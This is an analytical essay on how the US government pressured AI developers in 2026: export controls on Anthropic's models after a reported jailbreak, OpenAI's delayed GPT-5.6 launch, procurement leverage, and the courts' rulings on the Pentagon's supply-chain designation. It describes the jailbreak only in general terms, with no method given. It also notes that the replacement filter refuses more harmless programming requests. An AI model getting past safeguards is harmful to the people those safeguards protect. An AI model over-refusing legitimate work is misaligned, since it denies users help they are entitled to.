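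The notice required a licence for any export or transfer of the two models to any country or any "foreign person". This included foreigners inside the United States, because export rules treat releasing controlled technology to them as a "deemed export" to their home country. The requirement therefore covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times.

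Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it could obey the rule about foreigners only by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans. It did so that night.

### Whether remote use is an export

The government's power to do this depends on what a foreign user receives. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

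In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing rules do not clearly cover such use, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

He distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its answers, and access to it. The weights are the technology itself, so export law fits them best. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees, perhaps including some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government. A model's answers might also count as technology if they contained information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign access,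 the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them.

The Commerce Department would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities through its answers, access looks more like a release. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is a good guide to how the rules have treated such cases, but it does not reduce the danger of distillation.

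The provisions Lutnick cited were also a poor fit for the case. One concerns use by military intelligence services in a group of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but his letter covered citizens of every foreign country. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House asked what evidence there was of a military intelligence use, and whether the department had followed the consultation process the law requires for emerging technologies. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

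Anthropic could also have invoked an exemption for software that has already spread widely. That defence is hard to reconcile with the argument that users never receive the software, although lawyers often plead inconsistent defences. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to decide the question. A similar question had been left open in the Netherlands because Ron Fouchier complied.

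### Two accounts of the flaw

Sacks and Anthropic agree that a tester found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how dangerous it was and whether Anthropic refused to cooperate.

Sacks posted his account the day after the letter. He said the warning came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, and that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but Amodei refused. Sacks also said that the flaw could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety. The government then imposed the controls "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. A senior official gave Politico a similar version, calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted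 in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration and thought it exposed only minor, previously known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling models on such grounds would stop all new releases.

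In a second account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic identified Amazon's researchers as the source of the report. It acknowledged one result more serious than those it had described on 12 June, but said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same result.

Anthropic's technical claim is easier to check than Sacks's because the company named the models it had tested. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But CAISI's public reporting was suspended, so Anthropic's statement was the only evidence outsiders had of this.

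Sacks's claim that Amodei refused is also plausible, because a chief executive who thought a flaw was trivial would have had good reason not to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic did not mention a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model in either of its statements, and the four House members asked Lutnick whether he had made one. If he had, the letter carried out a threat after Anthropic refused the request; if not, the government went straight to an order. Either possibility would worry another company with a powerful model ready for release.

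The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the letter. It does not fully explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to vetted partners. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports concern that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. That would better explain the focus on foreigners, but Semafor could not establish which organisation it was or how it had gained access.

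Others suspected a grudge, since the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over its designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This is consistent with a grudge, but also with the official explanation, which concerned a flaw in one company's safeguards.

### How the controls ended

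Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and trained a new filter. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

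Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if the company did not keep these commitments. The agreement therefore gave the government some influence over models that Anthropic had not yet built.

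Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. It said the standard it hoped to develop with the government and its rivals would be voluntary, but its own commitments were less voluntary because it made them under the threat of renewed controls.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the withdrawal weakened American allies' cyber capabilities, and some European lawmakers said it had exposed a "kill switch" in Washington. The benefits of the withdrawal are harder to identify. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could have got the same help from another company's model throughout those 19 days. The government may have feared that someone would extend the technique to more dangerous tasks, but it has published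 no evidence for this.

### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. It showed the government its plans and the model's abilities, and officials asked it to begin with a small group of customers. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to around 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced this as "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. His statement is unusually good evidence that a request changed what a company did.

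OpenAI complied, but wrote that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", since the process kept the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer systems.

The Center for American Progress writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic. There is no public evidence that an official threatened OpenAI, but no threat was needed to get it to agree, because everyone in the industry knew about the letter of 12 June.

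OpenAI had been willing to cooperate before that letter. Within days of the June order, it promised the government early access to its covered models, and Altman said the order "gets the balance right". But giving officials early access is different from delaying a release to customers, and OpenAI was still planning an open launch after the order was signed. Its earlier willingness to cooperate therefore does not explain the change of plan. Its own doubts about the model's safety probably do not explain it either, because it already had them when it made the original plan.

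OpenAI stressed that a limited preview offered the best route to a wider release within weeks. That reason makes sense only if the company thought the government could delay the release for longer. Complying also gave OpenAI a better chance of influencing the framework that officials were then writing. Fear of export controls, hope of influence and the prospect of only a short delay all favoured complying, so it is impossible to say how much each mattered. Only the fear of export controls clearly grew between 2 and 26 June.

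CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general sale on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* quotes a source who said the government had given the "green light". A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

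The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had changed its launch at the government's request and then delayed the model's wider release until after further tests and meetings. The best evidence for the White House's version would be a case in which a company declined a similar request, released its model and suffered no penalty.

### Purchasing as a lever

Export controls are a drastic threat, and the government might lose if a company challenged them in court. Tillipman describes a quieter, more durable pressure that the government can apply as a customer. The leading AI developers already sell to federal agencies and want to sell more. An agency can't require a licence to release a model, but it can decide what to buy and on what terms.

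Her main example is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses the security of cloud computing services. It began as White House guidance on how agencies should authorise them. Agencies came to rely on it because few could judge a cloud provider's security on their own. Approval became a practical requirement for any company that wanted their business, long before Congress wrote the programme into law.

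Tillipman thinks the review of AI models could follow the same course. Congress could make participation a condition of federal purchases, or the president could do so through procurement rules. Even without such a condition, an official comparing two bids can give a higher score to the company whose model has been through the government's tests. Participation is still optional at that stage, but a company that keeps losing contracts will soon treat it as compulsory. The preference can later become a minimum requirement.

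The pressure can also reach companies that have no federal contract. A contractor that builds another company's model into a product it sells to an agency may have to certify that the product meets federal terms, and it will then demand the same assurances from the model's developer. The Department of Energy already has a clause on ideological bias in AI that applies to subcontractors at every level.

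This is a forecast about AI, and Tillipman's own evidence suggests some limits. Contractors fought a Pentagon cybersecurity scheme for years and narrowed it. Purchasing rules also work slowly, whereas the export-control letter worked within hours. Like the federal rules on DNA synthesis, they have little influence over anyone who doesn't need federal money, such as a foreign laboratory that publishes its models' weights.

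For the large American developers, though, the argument is convincing. Each has federal business to lose, and each had watched the Pentagon turn a contract dispute with Anthropic into a government-wide ban. Tillipman's theory also helps explain why the companies welcomed an order that could not compel them. They did not want to upset a customer that also makes the rules, and they expected to help write the order's terms.

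### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. Two days later an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The tests and thresholds were classified. The White House also would not release the framework itself, although it was not classified, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

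OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller companies and those that publish their models' weights were mostly left out of the discussions. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the document. They argued that secrecy entrenched the biggest laboratories and left everyone else to guess at the rules.

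A small developer may never build a model powerful enough for the rules to affect it directly. But the threshold is classified, so the developer cannot know how close it is, and it may have to reassure investors and customers. The framework also matters to companies that only use AI. Officials help choose the trusted partners that get early access, and a security company that gets a model weeks before its competitors has a considerable advantage.

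There is a good case for keeping some of this secret, since developers could train their models to pass a published test and a description of the threats might help an attacker. Tillipman accepts this but sees no reason to hide the standard itself or to deny companies a way to challenge a designation. She wants CAISI to publish a common method and accredit outside testers, and the NSA to add classified details in an annex. The June order gives a company no enforceable right to see its assessment or appeal it.

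The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News, 40 days after the deadline for finishing it.

### Licence, request or law

Defenders and critics of the American approach are often talking about different things. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the draft order as about the mildest serious response the government could make to a real danger. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos Preview could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. The draft order set out a voluntary process with a deadline, and they warned that without such a process the government would still get access to models, but through private deals.

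Critics object mainly to what happened after Trump signed the order. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result licensing without a law, since the president in effect decides which models reach the public and when. It fears that he could favour a company in which his family has invested, or give his own party early access to a model before an election. These abuses are hypothetical, and the think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Its stronger argument is that, because the rules are unpublished, outsiders could not tell a legitimate decision from a corrupt one. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system opaque and "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

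Just Security's article argues that review should be compulsory, because a voluntary scheme can't restrain a developer that is reckless or changes its mind. It calls hacking a good place to start, since testers can judge fairly objectively whether a model exploits a software flaw. Shortly before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had also urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

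A compulsory test of hacking ability would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, however, because nobody doubted that the underlying model was good at hacking. The dispute was about how serious a gap in its safeguards had to be before the government should act, and the industry had no agreed scale for that. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would grade a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. The scale would help a regulator, but developers would have an interest in setting a high threshold for intervention.

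On the day it withdrew Fable 5, Anthropic also called for a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a transparent process. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and court review, and might let Congress override them. It names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early congressional attempts to address some of these issues. The Remote Access Security Act would instead extend export controls to remote use, which could give a future letter like Lutnick's a firmer legal basis without requiring a public standard for when to send one.

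Requiring officials to convince a judge would answer the main complaint about the June letter, because they would have to present their evidence. The effect would depend largely on what they had to prove. If the government could block a model only when it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, the law might not cover a model that made serious cyberattacks much easier without making any particular catastrophe imminent. The government could then only ask the developer to hold that model back.

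Any such law would normally need Trump's signature, and his position shifted quickly in May and June. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that on 21 May he put off signing the order because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed it on 2 June, and his commerce secretary sent Anthropic the letter on 12 June.

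## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the law on official pressure

In June 2026 the American government invoked national security to make AI companies hold back their models. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had invoked it to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because the company would not let the military use its model Claude for two purposes. Anthropic was legally free to refuse. Two federal courts, applying different laws, have since reached opposite conclusions about the designation. The dispute raises the question of how hard officials may press a private party that refuses them, which the Supreme Court had already considered in cases about books, gun insurance and social media.

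### The two uses Anthropic excluded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

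That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law did not address some of the surveillance AI made possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The objection to autonomous weapons could therefore weaken as models improve, while the objection to surveillance depends largely on whether Congress changes the law.

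Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model it had already delivered.

### Why the Pentagon wanted no restrictions

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The principle behind the order has some force. Congress and the president already limit what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits is making military policy without answering to voters. There was also a practical worry, since no commander would want to depend on a call to a supplier during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

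These are good reasons for the Pentagon to change suppliers, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but much weaker reasons to punish the company. The promise to use Claude only lawfully also did not address Amodei's complaint that the law on surveillance was out of date.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential.

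Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, mentions the deal only when describing a leaked memo by Amodei. In it, he dismissed as "safety theater" a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on. The memo is poor evidence of the contract's terms, since Amodei was angry and runs a rival company. Given Hegseth's January order, OpenAI presumably accepted the "any lawful use" wording, perhaps with technical safeguards instead of contractual bans. If so, Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the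 two excluded uses but may not have stopped the Pentagon from using other AI for them. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### What a supply-chain designation does

A designation excludes a company from supplying technology for sensitive military systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Congress first created a power to make such designations in 2010 because it feared hostile suppliers could slip malicious code or faulty parts into military networks. Hegseth invoked two laws on 3 March 2026, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court.

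| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | A supplier may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product or system |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
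| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

The California case also covered the public orders that Trump and Hegseth gave on 27 February, which went much further than either law. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department conceded in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the 2010 law, they could even use it as a general tool for writing military software.

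By then Hegseth's broader announcement had already led more than 100 business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A vague threat from a large customer can thus change how companies behave even when no law applies to them.

### The California ruling

Lin blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported that Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained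 dozens of factual errors.

On 27 August she ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can then win by proving that it would have done the same regardless of the speech.

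Much of the evidence of motive came from officials. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He dated the memo 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

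The government's best argument was that it acted because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, not because the company spoke publicly. Amodei had warned about AI for years without any penalty, and Hegseth acted only after the refusal. Lin replied that the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years, and that nobody there had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Her reply is persuasive about the severity of the government's response but less so about its timing, because Amodei's public statement of 26 February was also Anthropic's refusal.

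The government filed its whole record in public, so the judge could test its claims about national security. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic could do this, and stopped relying on the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future model, although the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Meanwhile, other agencies were talking with Anthropic about how to use Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

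Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, that the company did not fit the 2010 law's definition, and that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures. She rejected only Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), observers expected the government to appeal.

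### The appeals ruling in Washington

Companies that challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On 8 April the court declined to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that they also saw no proof that the dispute had chilled Anthropic's speech during the case.

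On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, describes the majority's reading of the law in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Congress was concerned with hostile actors, but the majority gave the key words their neutral dictionary meanings, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. On its reading, to "manipulate" a product is to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and to "deny" is to decline to allow something.

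This reading makes some sense, because if a contract stops the military from using a tool it depends on, the tool is equally unavailable whether the supplier acted from malice or conscience. Henderson pointed out, however, that it makes a security risk of any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. She thought Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

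The two courts could both be right about the statutes. The 2010 law refers to an adversary who may "subvert" a system, which implies bad intent more strongly than "manipulate" does. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government made a similar point on 3 September, when it told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions". But the rulings conflict on the Constitution. Lin found unlawful retaliation, while the majority in Washington held that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) argues that the company was designated because it refused contract terms, not because of its speech.

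On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company said the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

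Unless the full court intervenes, a company can win in California and still lose its Pentagon business under the 2018 law. The government has other means of pressure. Tillipman describes a presidential memorandum from June that directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its AI policies. The directive also covers subcontractors. An AI company that wants to keep a restriction the Pentagon dislikes must therefore be able to afford to lose the Pentagon's business.

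### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may ask for silence and argue for it forcefully, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban. It is hard to tell persuasion from threats when officials choose their words carefully.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or punish anyone, but its notices thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and mentioned its duty to recommend obscenity prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done. One distributor, who had received at least 35 notices, stopped selling the listed books and returned unsold copies. The court held that this system of informal censorship was unconstitutional.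 It reasoned that people do not lightly ignore a public officer's thinly veiled threats, so the distributor's compliance was not voluntary.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator with much more power. After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's head of financial regulation, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she had also privately told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. A claim of this kind succeeds if, in context, people could reasonably understand the official's conduct as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech. The court used four factors that lower courts had developed:

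1. the official's word choice and tone
2. whether the official had regulatory authority over the recipient
3. whether the recipient perceived a threat
4. whether the official referred to adverse consequences

No single factor settles a case, and judges may consider others. The NRA's victory did not bring it damages, because an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune, since the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

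*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided a few weeks after *Vullo*, made such claims harder to bring. Two states and five social media users said federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to sue, without deciding whether anyone had been coerced. Because the plaintiffs sought an order against future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them in response to a particular official's actions. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before many of the officials' requests.

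Together, these cases leave a gap in the law on official pressure. The company that receives a request usually knows best what officials said, but it may prefer to stay on good terms with them rather than sue. Its customers or users have more reason to sue but seldom know enough to prove what caused the company's decision.

### Why officials ask before they order

Courts treat an order against publication, a prior restraint, much more sceptically than a request. In June 1971 the New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. The attorney general, John Mitchell, sent the newspaper a telegram asking it to stop and return the documents. It refused, and the next day the government obtained a temporary court order. The Washington Post and then other newspapers began publishing from the same study, and the government sued the Post as well. On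 30 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint.

The order had kept the Times from publishing the documents for only about two weeks, and the court case drew much more attention to them. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed such an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Officials can rarely prove that, and trying may require them to reveal more secrets. British governments have obtained injunctions against broadcasters and newspapers more easily, but they too have usually tried persuasion first.

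The American government had a better case in 1979. The Progressive, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on unclassified sources and interviews. The magazine sent material from the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, but refused when officials asked it to remove the sensitive parts. In March Judge Robert Warren barred publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers even privately developed ideas about nuclear weapons. He reasoned that wrongly restricting some of the magazine's speech would do less harm than wrongly allowing publication, which could contribute to nuclear war.

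The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the Progressive published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the injunction was lawful.

The case clearly illustrates the holdout problem. Even a court order backed by a specific law could bind only the magazine and those working with it, while others could assemble the same facts. A request has the same weakness, but the government loses much less when it fails, because officials do not have to prove anything to a judge or risk an unfavourable precedent.

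American officials had a further reason to ask in 2026, because Congress had not given them the power to license AI models. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that courts would probably accept a licensing scheme for releasing models if Congress passed it and gave developers procedural safeguards. In their view, a government attempt to classify privately produced AI research would face the much stricter test of the Pentagon Papers case. If they are right, the main obstacle to an open licensing system for models is the lack of a statute, not the First Amendment.

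### The four factors and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, made at the government's request, shows how hard it is to apply the *Vullo* factors without inside information.

Nobody has published the request, so its wording and tone are unknown. OpenAI described a cooperative process, and a White House official insisted that companies alone decide when to release models. A polite request would count in the government's favour but would not settle the matter, since the Rhode Island commission had also been polite.

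The government's authority points more clearly towards coercion. The Commerce Department had just used export controls against Anthropic. The department's legal power to do so was doubtful, but OpenAI could not count on a court to rule in time to save a product launch. A request from the Commerce Department would carry a stronger implied threat than one from a scientific adviser with no power over OpenAI.

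OpenAI gave up the open launch that Sam Altman said it had planned, which is some reason to think it felt threatened, though it has not said so. Its internal emails and board papers might show whether fear of a ban mattered more than hope of influence.

There is no public evidence that anyone mentioned adverse consequences, though Anthropic's experience may have made that unnecessary. According to Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals case, Hegseth had publicly celebrated the action against Fable 5 as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. Other developers could easily have seen the two disputes as connected. But if a recent action against one company turned every later request into a threat, officials could hardly ask the industry for anything. A court would probably want some link between the action and the request, such as an official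 raising Anthropic's case in a conversation with OpenAI.

A judge might find coercion plausible enough on the public record to let a lawsuit continue, but not proven. The most useful missing facts are the text of the request, which official made it, and what OpenAI expected to happen if it refused.

OpenAI is the obvious plaintiff, but it has little reason to sue. A business that had to wait for GPT-5.6 could show more easily than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* that the government caused the delay, because Altman had said what OpenAI planned to do without the request. But the delay ended on 9 July, so to get an order against future requests, the business would have to show that officials were likely to delay another model it wanted.

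### Whether releasing a model is speech

Even clear coercion violates the rule in *Vullo* only if officials are trying to suppress speech. Lin did not have to decide whether Claude was speech, because Amodei's public statements plainly were. OpenAI's case is harder because the government wanted to delay a product, and nothing suggests it objected to the company's opinions.

The First Amendment may protect some parts of a model but not others. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to export his encryption program, and a federal court held that its source code was speech. According to Mark and Scher, that decision does not bind other courts, and later judges have treated code as both expressive and functional. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss,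 but not the model's weights, which are machine instructions that people cannot read.

They also think it probably protects the text a model produces, as the speech of the person using the model as a tool. On that view, the people who wanted to use GPT-5.6 may have a better claim than OpenAI. The free-speech organisation FIRE (2026) and its allies go further, arguing in a brief for Anthropic that a developer's choices about a model's design and safeguards are protected speech, much as an editor's are. If courts accepted this, they would have to examine government pressure to change a model's answers much more closely.

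None of these arguments would guarantee OpenAI a win. The request seems to have concerned GPT-5.6's ability to help with hacking, and courts give the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. OpenAI would have a stronger case if officials had delayed the model because of how it answered political questions.

A company that cannot rely on free speech could argue instead that officials exceeded their legal powers. Anthropic won in California partly on that ground. Lin treated Hegseth's social media post as a reviewable decision because in it he told contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic immediately. Officials who only ask a company to wait, and say it may refuse, have not clearly made a decision a court could review.
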